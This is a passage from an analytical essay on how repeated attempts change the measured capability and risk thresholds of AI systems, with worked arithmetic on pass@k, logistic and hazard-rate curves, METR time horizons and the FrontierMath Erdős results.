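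The method assumes that attempts are independent and that each task has a fixed success probability p, strictly between zero and one. This leaves out a system that studies its failed attempts and tries something different, as a programmer does after reading an error message. It also leaves out impossible tasks. If a model has failed a task 50 times out of 50, the forecast for a million attempts depends on whether p is small or zero. With the beta distribution, that forecast comes from the assumed shape of the curve near zero, where there are hardly any data. This seems to work well for averages over ordinary benchmarks, but a forecast for a single dangerous act on which every attempt has failed would rest mostly on the assumed shape.

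### Training for the first attempt

Since pass@1 and pass@k measure different things, training can improve one without improving the other. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes this claim about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent advances in reasoning. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. The paper compares models' pass@k before and after this training, across a range of benchmarks, model families and training algorithms.

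Its main finding is that the original, or "base", model could already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses. Training made the successful lines more frequent but also narrowed the range of reasoning, so the base model could occasionally solve some problems that the trained one could not.

Suppose a hypothetical base model has a 5% chance (p) of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. After training, p rises to 80% on 60 of the problems and falls to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 problems and the trained model about 48. With 18 attempts, both solve about 60. With 100 attempts, the base model solves more than 99, while the trained model still solves only 60.

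If real training works like this, it would greatly raise scores on a test that allows one attempt per task, but someone who can make many attempts would succeed no more often than before, and perhaps less often. The danger from such a person would have existed before the training, and a single-attempt test would have missed it.

However, "already available in the base model" can be a weak claim, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The claim matters in practice only if k is a number of attempts someone could realistically make. Under a generous enough definition, raising p from one in a billion to one in ten only sharpens an existing ability, yet it makes a task that was impossible on any realistic budget easy. Large k also inflates scores through lucky guesses whenever a test checks only the final answer. The finding dates from April 2025, so it doesn't cover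 the models that have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

### Five open problems out of 68

In September 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, published a set of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, and a computer checked it, so they could not succeed by guessing. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other four models solved none.

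Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, and the total rose to five.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The further attempts had larger budgets and varying set-ups, so the increase from two solved problems to five should not be read as a pass@k curve. Every solution to the three added problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under a strict limit of $300 per attempt.

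The benchmark's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), allows a slightly cleaner comparison. Astra's prices were not yet public during the first run, so the software counted its spending at about half the true rate. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had cost around $550. Astra solved three problems in the first run with that larger budget, but Epoch AI disqualified the solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. The extra attempts then added problem 548, at a cost within the same range, and problem 571, which cost more. Repetition alone may therefore account for only one of the added problems, and even that is uncertain because there were so few attempts and the set-up also changed.

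The results are better evidence of how much p varies between problems. Apart from the 20 attempts in the table, Epoch AI counted 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, all of which failed. That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts overall, or about 7%. If p had been 7% on every problem, the chance of solving problem 74 six times out of six would have been about 1 in 7 million. Astra's p seems to have been close to 1 on two problems, middling on three, and low on most of the rest. Two to five failures are weak evidence about any one of the 56 problems, but the 172 failures together are stronger evidence that p was low on most of them. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%.

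Repeated successes on the same problem sometimes used different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. The two solutions to problem 1 are essentially the same. This leaves open whether attempts that share their reasoning should count as separate attempts.

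The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first run. Problems that Astra failed to solve were not necessarily out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single large release of proofs by OpenAI.

AI companies rarely say how many attempts failed when they announce a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom call such solutions "a numerator without a denominator". One success in three attempts and one in 30,000 can lead to the same announcement, but they imply very different chances of success per attempt. The number of failures matters as much as the success when estimating what someone with a small budget could do.

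### When nobody can tell which attempt worked

Lean made the Erdős results easy to use because it could easily pick out the valid proofs from more than a hundred failures. Most of mathematics has no such checker. First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems, with proofs written in ordinary language, and thirty experts had to meet to grade them. Thousands of such proofs would require a very large number of referees. The best system, which used Astra but put much more computing into each problem, got nine right at a total cost of $1,888. Astra on its own got seven right for $36.

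Without a checker, pass@k overstates what a person gets from repeated attempts. To measure by how much, Brown and colleagues took the 10,000 answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to each MATH problem and tried three common ways of choosing one: taking the most frequent answer, taking the one that a second model rates highest, or combining the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share for which the best method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

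A majority vote fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer turns up once in a thousand attempts and a wrong one turns up 300 times, a larger sample makes the wrong one more certain to win. More attempts are more likely to include a correct answer, but a majority vote will not select one that rare.

Chen and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with an improved Codex model. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers chose a single program without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%.

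Automatic checkers can also be wrong, and more attempts give them more chances to pass a bad answer. A checker that wrongly passes one bad answer in 1,000 will probably pass at least one in 1,000 bad attempts, and pass@k will count it as a success. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program, though they got similar results when they repeated their analysis without those problems. Checkers can also reject correct answers. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the benchmark itself lists as correct.

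Many harmful acts don't require anyone to choose between attempts. An intruder who tries 10,000 passwords doesn't have to work out which one is right, because the right one opens the account. Similarly, a fraudster can send 10,000 deceptive messages and wait for replies. For acts like these, the relevant figure is the 98% of problems with at least one correct attempt, not the 41% for which voting could identify the correct answer.

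For other acts, the hard part is picking out the option that works. A model might write 10,000 designs for a device, only one of which would work. If the only way to find that one is to build the devices, the number of attempts is limited by how many someone can build, not by how many designs the model writes.

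## Do many attempts flatten the threshold or only move it?

As long as p is above zero, more attempts raise the chance of success at every level of capability. The argument against the danger threshold also requires that many attempts turn a steep rise in danger into a gradual one. They might instead leave the rise about as steep but start it at a lower level of capability, in which case the threshold would still exist and AI systems would reach it sooner.

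The answer depends on whether one counts successes or only checks whether there is at least one. The calculations in this section use invented curves and numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, not to estimate any real risk.

### One target and a thousand attempts

Suppose that p for a single fixed target follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use most often for yes-or-no outcomes:

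p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m))).

Here x is the system's capability, m is the capability at which it succeeds half the time, and b is the steepness of the curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which applies methods from educational testing to language models, uses a curve of this kind for the chance that a model answers a question correctly. It then puts that chance into the usual formula for k attempts.

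On this curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(b(x − m)), so each extra unit of capability x multiplies the odds by e^b. When the chance of success p is small, it almost equals the odds, so it grows by nearly the same factor.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 independent attempts. Each row is a step up in capability that multiplies the odds by ten.

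| Odds of success per attempt | p | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 91 | almost 100% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 | almost 100% |

The expected number of successes grows about tenfold with each step until p gets close to its maximum, and no point in that column marks where danger begins. The last column, which describes the same system making the same attempts, starts near zero, makes most of its climb within two steps, and then stays near 100%.

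To find where the last column crosses 50%, note that one attempt fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(b(x − m))), so all k fail with probability (1 + e^(b(x − m)))^−k. Setting this to one half gives

e^(b(x − m)) = 2^(1/k) − 1.

For large k the right-hand side is close to 0.693/k, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Taking logarithms again puts the midpoint at

x = m − (ln k + 0.37)/b.

By the same steps, the chance of at least one success reaches 10% when the odds per attempt are about 0.105/k and 90% when they are about 2.30/k. The odds must rise about 22-fold between these points, which requires capability to increase by about (ln 22)/b, or 3.08/b. With one attempt, the odds must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which requires an increase of 4.39/b.

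| Attempts (k) | p at the midpoint | Midpoint moves down by | Width from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.39/b |
| 10 | 6.7% | 2.63/b | 3.20/b |
| 100 | 0.69% | 4.97/b | 3.10/b |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 7.27/b | 3.09/b |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007% | 14.18/b | 3.08/b |

With a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 50% when p is only about 0.07%. At that point, a tester who makes 100 runs would see no successes 93% of the time. On a logistic curve, many attempts move the threshold down a long way and make it slightly sharper, since the range in which the chance goes from 10% to 90% is about 30% narrower than with a single attempt.

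The inference about expected successes still holds, because k times p rises without a threshold. But a threshold remains for anyone who cares whether a success happens at all, for example because the first one would be irreversible.

### Why the curve moves without spreading out

When p is small and k is large, (1 − p)^k is almost exactly e^(−kp), so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−kp). Epidemiologists use the same formula for infections, and *Generalised Linear Models for Dependent Binary Outcomes* (2019) derives it for influenza. Someone exposed to infection at a steady rate Λ escapes with probability e^(−Λ) and is infected with probability 1 − e^(−Λ). If the logarithm of Λ is a weighted sum of the person's risk factors, the chance of infection follows a complementary log-log curve.

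For repeated attempts, kp replaces Λ. Its logarithm is ln k + ln p, and at the low end of a logistic curve, ln p rises linearly with capability. More attempts add a constant to that line, which shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape.

With many attempts, raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 50% takes 1.88/b of capability, but raising it from 50% to 90% takes only 1.20/b. Someone who expected a symmetrical curve would therefore have less time between 50% and 90% than they thought.

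The Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, also helps explain why the curve keeps its shape. *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* (2025) uses the connection between this distribution and the complementary log-log curve in its proofs. If the height of each jump by Barak's athlete at the hurdle is skill plus luck, the best of a thousand jumps is much higher than a typical jump, but it isn't more variable. The best of a second thousand would probably reach a similar height. When the luck follows a logistic distribution, the best result of a large set follows a Gumbel distribution, and a larger set raises its average without changing its spread.

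An athlete who gets a thousand tries at every hurdle is therefore much like a better athlete who gets one try. There is still a height the athlete will almost certainly clear and another, not much higher, that they almost certainly won't.

### How fast p falls at low capability

All this assumes that p falls exponentially as capability decreases, as a logistic curve does at its low end. More generally, for any curve relating p to capability, when k is large the chance of at least one success goes from 10% to 90% as p rises about 22-fold around 1/k. The width of the threshold is therefore the increase in capability needed to raise p 22-fold in that range.

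If p falls more slowly than exponentially, changing it by a given factor takes more capability the smaller p gets, so additional attempts widen the threshold. If p falls faster than exponentially, the same change takes less capability as p gets smaller, so additional attempts narrow the threshold. The table gives the threshold's width for four curves, each as a multiple of its width with one attempt.

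| How p falls at low capability | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance below m | 14 | 450 |
| Exponentially (logistic curve) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Like the tail of a bell curve | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| By the law of Hu and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In the first row, many attempts flatten the threshold, as the argument requires. The last row uses p = exp(−c·N^−α), where N is model size, with capability measured as log N. On this curve, a thousand attempts make the threshold more than seven times narrower. It is the only one of the four curves based on measurements of very small success rates, so the little evidence that exists favours a sharper threshold. However, that evidence comes from small models and short tasks, and some of the tasks did not fit the curve.

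The threshold's width also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Capability has no natural unit, and stretching some parts of the scale while squeezing others can make almost any rising curve look logistic. A width of 3.08/b therefore means little unless we know how much training, money or time it takes to gain one unit of capability.

Two extreme cases don't depend on the scale. In the first, p is exactly zero below some level. Suppose that a system cannot enter a network without a certain credential, and that each attempt with the credential succeeds 1 time in 100. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success jumps from zero to 99.996% when the system gets the credential. More attempts make this jump larger, but they can't move the threshold any lower, because p is zero until the system has the credential.

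In the other extreme case, luck keeps p above some minimum. Anyone who makes 30,000 random guesses will probably open the four-digit lock from the earlier example, and a cleverer guesser does little better. With that many guesses there is no capability threshold, because even the least capable system is dangerous. The risk then depends on how many guesses the lock allows.

### From capability to dates

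Time is a scale that everybody shares, and the same arithmetic works for dates. Suppose successes occur at an average rate equal to the number of attempts per year times p. If attempts are independent, this rate is also the hazard rate of the first success, meaning the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it hasn't yet. Suppose also that the rate grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(gt), where t is time in years.

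If this growth has gone on for long enough, almost all of the expected successes so far come from the recent past, and their total is the current rate divided by g. The chance that the first success has already happened is therefore

1 − e^(−rate/g),

which is the complementary log-log curve again, with time in place of capability. Actuaries use a close relative of it for adult deaths, whose hazard rate also grows roughly exponentially with age. The expected total has to rise 22-fold, from 0.105 to 2.30, for the chance to go from 10% to 90%. At growth rate g this takes 3.08/g years.

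| Growth in attempts × p per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Effect of ten times as many attempts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.4 | 3.3 years earlier |
| 4-fold | 2.2 | 1.7 years earlier |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 1 year earlier |
| 100-fold | 0.7 | 6 months earlier |

If the expected rate of successes grows tenfold a year, the chance that at least one has occurred rises from 10% to 90% in about 1.3 years. Over that period, the rate rises from about one success every four years to more than five a year. Making ten times as many attempts throughout would make the period start a year earlier but last just as long.

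Growth in the number of attempts and in p both count towards g. If attempts double and p rises fivefold each year, their product rises tenfold each year. Developers can also trade one against the other. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) considers model size, training data and the number of attempts together under a limited budget, and concludes that repeated attempts can make it worthwhile to train a model on more data than would be best if only training costs mattered.

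Nobody knows g for any catastrophic act, so tenfold growth is only an example. AISI's doubling times for cyberattack tasks don't measure g, because they track the length of task that models can complete, while g depends on how often models succeed at one fixed task and how often anyone tries.

Constant growth is also a simplification, because p rises in steps when companies release new models. Suppose the rate of success stays at 0.05 a year for two years, then rises a hundredfold to 5 a year on the day of a release. Average growth is still tenfold a year, but the chance of a success within the following year jumps from 5% to 99% that day. If p stops rising, or defenders cut off attempts, the window can instead become much longer than 3.08/g, or the chance may never reach 90%.

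### A smooth world or a smooth forecast

The 1.3-year window describes a gradual change in probability, which can reflect either gradual events or uncertainty about a sudden one. The first success would happen on a particular day, and the world need not look half catastrophic the day before.

If 100 separate targets have difficulties spread evenly over ten steps of capability, and each step multiplies the odds of success by ten, someone who makes many attempts at each target will break into roughly ten more with each step. Each target has its own narrow threshold, a little over one step wide, but the total number broken rises steadily because the targets differ in difficulty. People can count the broken targets, see the trend continuing and protect those that are left. The same mixing of difficulties produced the power laws in the earlier results on repeated sampling.

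The chart's line for the 100 targets also describes a single target of unknown difficulty that is equally likely to fall at any of the ten steps. A forecaster would give it a 10% chance of having fallen after one step, 20% after two, and so on. But the target stays intact until somebody breaks into it, so the probability rises gradually while the break-in happens all at once.

The forecaster also learns less along the way in the second case. After three steps in the first case, about 30 broken targets confirm the forecast. After three steps in the second, the only evidence is an intact target, which would look the same whether it was going to fall at the fourth step or the tenth. Its survival is a poor reason for confidence, because the chance that it falls at the next step rises the longer it survives, from 1 in 10 at the start to 1 in 5 after five steps and near certainty after nine.

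Single training runs have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues, whose models mostly either mastered a skill or failed at it, add that this split can appear abruptly at a model size well below the one at which most runs succeed. Between those two sizes, runs can succeed but usually fail. A developer who trains one model at each size will probably see only failures in that range, even though another run of the same size might have succeeded.

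A steady trend on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that any particular act will become possible gradually. Models master a benchmark's many tasks one after another, so the average score resembles the case with 100 targets. Someone worried about a single irreversible act may be in the position of the forecaster with one target, in which case the smooth line shows only their uncertainty.

### Scaling curves with up to 10,000 attempts

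In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined how the number of attempts changes the relation between capability and success in real models. They chose the Pythia family, using models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its developers had also published partly trained versions of each model. This gave them a range of about five orders of magnitude in training compute, the total calculation used to train a model.

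They tested each version on 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 harder ones from MATH, making at least 16,384 attempts per problem. They then fitted the average pass@k with the formula

−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

where C is training compute. E is the part of the shortfall that more compute doesn't remove, and α determines how quickly the rest shrinks. The researchers fitted E, A and α separately for each number of attempts.

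| Problems | Attempts | E | Highest possible pass@k under the fit | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | about 2 | 14% | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | 10,000 | about 0 | 100% | 0.38 |
| MATH | 10,000 | 0.45 | 64% | 0.58 |

On GSM8K, more attempts removed the ceiling, which was practically gone by 100 attempts, and tripled the exponent. A caption in the paper gives a smaller change in the exponent, from about 0.15 to 0.3. Many attempts clearly didn't flatten these curves, since tenfold more compute cuts the part of the shortfall above E by about 24% in the first row, 58% in the second and 74% in the third.

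The value of E describes Pythia models and the fitted formula, and a different way of training can get past it, so the ceilings are not limits on what AI can do. In the study by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved over 98% of a set of MATH problems with 10,000 attempts, well above the 64% in the last row.

Moving the threshold sideways is enough to make this measure steeper, so the larger exponents don't mean that the threshold has become narrower either. Suppose that p on one task doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. With a single attempt, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 6.2, a cut of 10%. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 86%, and its negative logarithm falls by 68%. The model improves by the same amount in both cases, but the additional attempts have moved the steep part of the curve down to where this model is.

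*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a matching pattern on the HumanEval programming problems. For a given amount of training compute, the negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models trained with more compute. This would be expected if training and repetition both move a model along the same S-curve. It also fits the sideways shift that Brown and colleagues found between models of one family.

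Even after steepening, the GSM8K curve is broad. Under the fitted formula, raising the share of problems solved at least once in 10,000 attempts from 10% to 90% takes about 3,700 times as much training compute. But this range is for a set of 128 problems, and differences in their difficulty could account for most of it. The logistic calculation applies to a single problem, and the paper doesn't report the range for any single problem.

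Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well models trained with less compute could forecast the one trained with the most. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem on GSM8K, the forecast became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of that model's training compute, and the error in the negative logarithm levelled off at around 10%. With 10,000 attempts, they needed models within a factor of about 30, and the relative error levelled off at a higher value, though still below 100%. The error may be higher partly because the quantity being forecast was close to zero. Fits that used only weaker models gave unreliable values for E, A and α.

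They had more stable results when they replaced training compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The fitted parameters settled even when the models took about 1/100,000 of the target's training compute. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and slightly worse at large k. The method also requires a correct solution to measure against, which testers may not have for a dangerous act that nobody has carried out.

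## How far can more attempts make up for less capability?

Repeated attempts lower the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous, so someone with a weak system and many attempts may be as dangerous as someone with a strong system and one attempt. The number of attempts needed to make up for a weaker system depends on how quickly p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, falls as tasks get longer.

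The most widely used data on this come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task on their own. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes by the time a person would need. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays over time, and the time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour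 tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For a task of length T and an agent with horizon h,

p = 2^(−T/h).

This would happen if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ended the attempt. It also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

The rule fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 32% as long as its horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's figures were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for the horizon, a ratio of 25%. Ord called the evidence suggestive and left open whether the rule would hold for other kinds of task.

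If each attempt has a small chance p of success, about 0.69/p independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. Under the half-life rule, that is about 0.69 × 2^(T/h) attempts, so the number needed doubles each time the task length T grows by one horizon h.

A task that would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks, can illustrate the formula, though the numbers do not estimate any real risk. A system with a 16-hour horizon has a p of 1 in 1,024 and needs about 710 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With a 32-hour horizon, p is 1 in 32 and about 22 attempts are enough, so doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours has about the same effect as making 32 times as many attempts. With an 8-hour horizon, an even chance would take about 727,000 attempts.

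Because the horizon is in the exponent, a small error in measuring it produces a very large error in the number of attempts. METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the same caution when Claude Mythos Preview reached that level. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

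*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Under the half-life rule, a system with a 66-hour horizon would need four attempts at the 160-hour task for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and a system with a 5-hour horizon would need about three billion.

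The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Instead of 710 attempts, the estimate would then be anywhere from 14 to 5.8 million.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a correction by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This is a standard model of how long things last, and it adds one number to the half-life rule:

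p = 2^(−(T/h)^κ).

The added number, κ, is the shape parameter. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life rule. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early stages is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and this consistency convinced Ord that Hamilton was right, even though an extra adjustable parameter always improves the fit. The models' values cluster around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people, and have changed little as models improved. Better models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but their rates did not fall more steeply as the task went on.

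The table gives the attempts needed for an even chance at the 160-hour task, again as an illustration.

| Time horizon | Constant hazard rate (κ = 1) | Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 727,000 | 195 |
| 16 hours | 710 | 22 |
| 32 hours | 22 | 6 |
| 64 hours | 4 | 3 |

With κ at 0.7, a system with a 16-hour horizon has a p of about 3% and needs about 22 attempts. Many more people can make 22 attempts than 710, so brute repetition becomes much more practical. A better model also helps less, since doubling the horizon from 16 to 32 hours cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about four instead of 32.

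Repetition helps even more on METR's own curve, the log-logistic p = 1/(1 + (T/h)^β), where β controls the steepness. If β is 1, the 80% length is a quarter of the horizon, as it roughly was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system with the 16-hour horizon then has a 1 in 11 chance of success per attempt and needs eight attempts. On this curve, the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

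The three curves give 710, 22 and 8 attempts for the same system and task. They nearly agree for tasks about as long as the horizon, but the task in the example is ten times as long. According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. He still slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the data can't settle which curve is right.

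### Averages over tasks and retries of one task

Using any of these curves to count retries is also a problem because each curve, like the earlier results on repeated sampling, averages over many different tasks. Someone who retries a task faces that task's own p.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the falling hazard rate may come entirely from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. The long tasks it completes are mostly those with low rates, so the average success rate declines more slowly than the half-life rule predicts, and the hazard rate can appear to fall. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant rates can produce any Weibull curve with κ up to 1 and any log-logistic curve with β up to 1.

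The difference greatly affects how many attempts are needed. If the log-logistic curve with β = 1 comes from such a mixture, a few easy tasks account for most of the 9% average p at ten times the horizon, and half of the tasks have a p below 1 in 1,024. Someone who picks one task at random and keeps retrying it would need about 620 attempts for an even chance of success. That is far more than the eight that the average seemed to imply, and almost as many as under the original half-life rule.

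Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's records of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, many of which each system had tried several times. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if task length alone determined p and runs were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average curve suggests.

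Zhao used the same kind of data to test more specifically whether the hazard rate is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at tasks twice as long. Two successes should be less likely than that if the hazard rate falls within tasks, and more likely if it rises.

No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In METR's older data, results for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising rate. The newer data were less clear. Results for three of five leading models pointed to a rising rate when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but none of the ten models' results did when the analysis included only tasks with times from actual human attempts. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, including that a long task is like a short one continued for longer.

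If the differences are mainly between tasks, a typical 160-hour task would take more than 22 attempts, though some would take only one or two.

The horizon is also an uneven measure of capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a critique of METR's chart, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real research work than on benchmarks.

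### Where a retry begins

All these counts of attempts assume that a failure sends the agent back to the start. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The agent needs two tries on average to complete the first step, and then one more to attempt the second. Because the second step fails half the time, the agent has to go through this twice on average, so completing two steps takes 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 tries. Each further step adds one try to the average so far and doubles the result, which gives 14 tries for three steps, 30 for four and 2,046 for ten.

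If progress is kept, the agent repeats only the step that failed. Each step takes two tries on average, so all ten take 20.

| Steps at 50% each | Average step tries if failure restarts the chain | Average step tries if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 62 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 20 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 40 |

Under the half-life rule, the 160-hour task is such a chain for a system with a 16-hour horizon, with ten 16-hour steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the system could save its progress after each step, it would finish after about 20 tries at individual steps, instead of hundreds of attempts at the whole task.

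Saved progress also makes a gain in capability matter less. If the success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, the average number of tries with restarts falls from 2,046 to 411. With saved progress, it falls only from 20 to about 17.

A threshold can remain even when progress is saved, because on a fixed budget the chance of finishing can still rise quickly with the success rate per step. With 30 attempts at individual steps, the chance of finishing all ten steps is 6% if each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, 41% at a success rate of 30%, 82% at 40%, and 98% at 50%. If each failure meant starting again from the first step, the chance at 50% would be only about 1%. Saving progress therefore lowers the threshold a lot. Its main effect is that the work needed grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

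A task is not all-or-nothing if completed steps stay completed and someone can tell which ones worked. Much software development is like this, because programmers can test each part and save it. A long proof in Lean is too, since a lemma the computer has checked remains valid when the next one fails. A break-in can also be like this, as long as stolen passwords keep working and nobody notices the intruder.

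Other tasks must succeed in a single pass. A failed step may use up material that is hard to replace, or alert a defender who then removes the intruder's access. In some tasks, mistakes become visible only at the end, so nobody knows which steps to keep. Saving progress also can't help with a step that has no chance of succeeding.

Agents can save some progress within an attempt by noticing and correcting mistakes. Ord took the constant hazard rate as a sign that the agents of 2025 were not very good at correcting themselves. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because they repaired failed subtasks, though combining results from people with different abilities could produce the same pattern.

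### One long attempt or ten short ones

A long attempt lets a model build on its own work, while several short ones give it fresh starts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal computing budgets. The researchers, most of them at AISI, used five benchmarks to test three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

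Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts it learned whether its answers were right. Each attempt was limited to between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and to 999 submitted answers. When the record of an attempt became too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

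McFadyen and colleagues compared long and short attempts by dividing a fixed number of tokens among one, two, five or ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the averages across models for one attempt and for ten, and the total token budget at which ten began to do better.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Ten do better from about |
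|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

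Fresh starts helped most on the first two benchmarks, where a model answers questions without tools. On the other three, a model works with files or programs that it can keep and improve during an attempt. On these, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt only near the largest budgets tested, when each short attempt had enough tokens to make real progress. This may be because restarting throws away useful work, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

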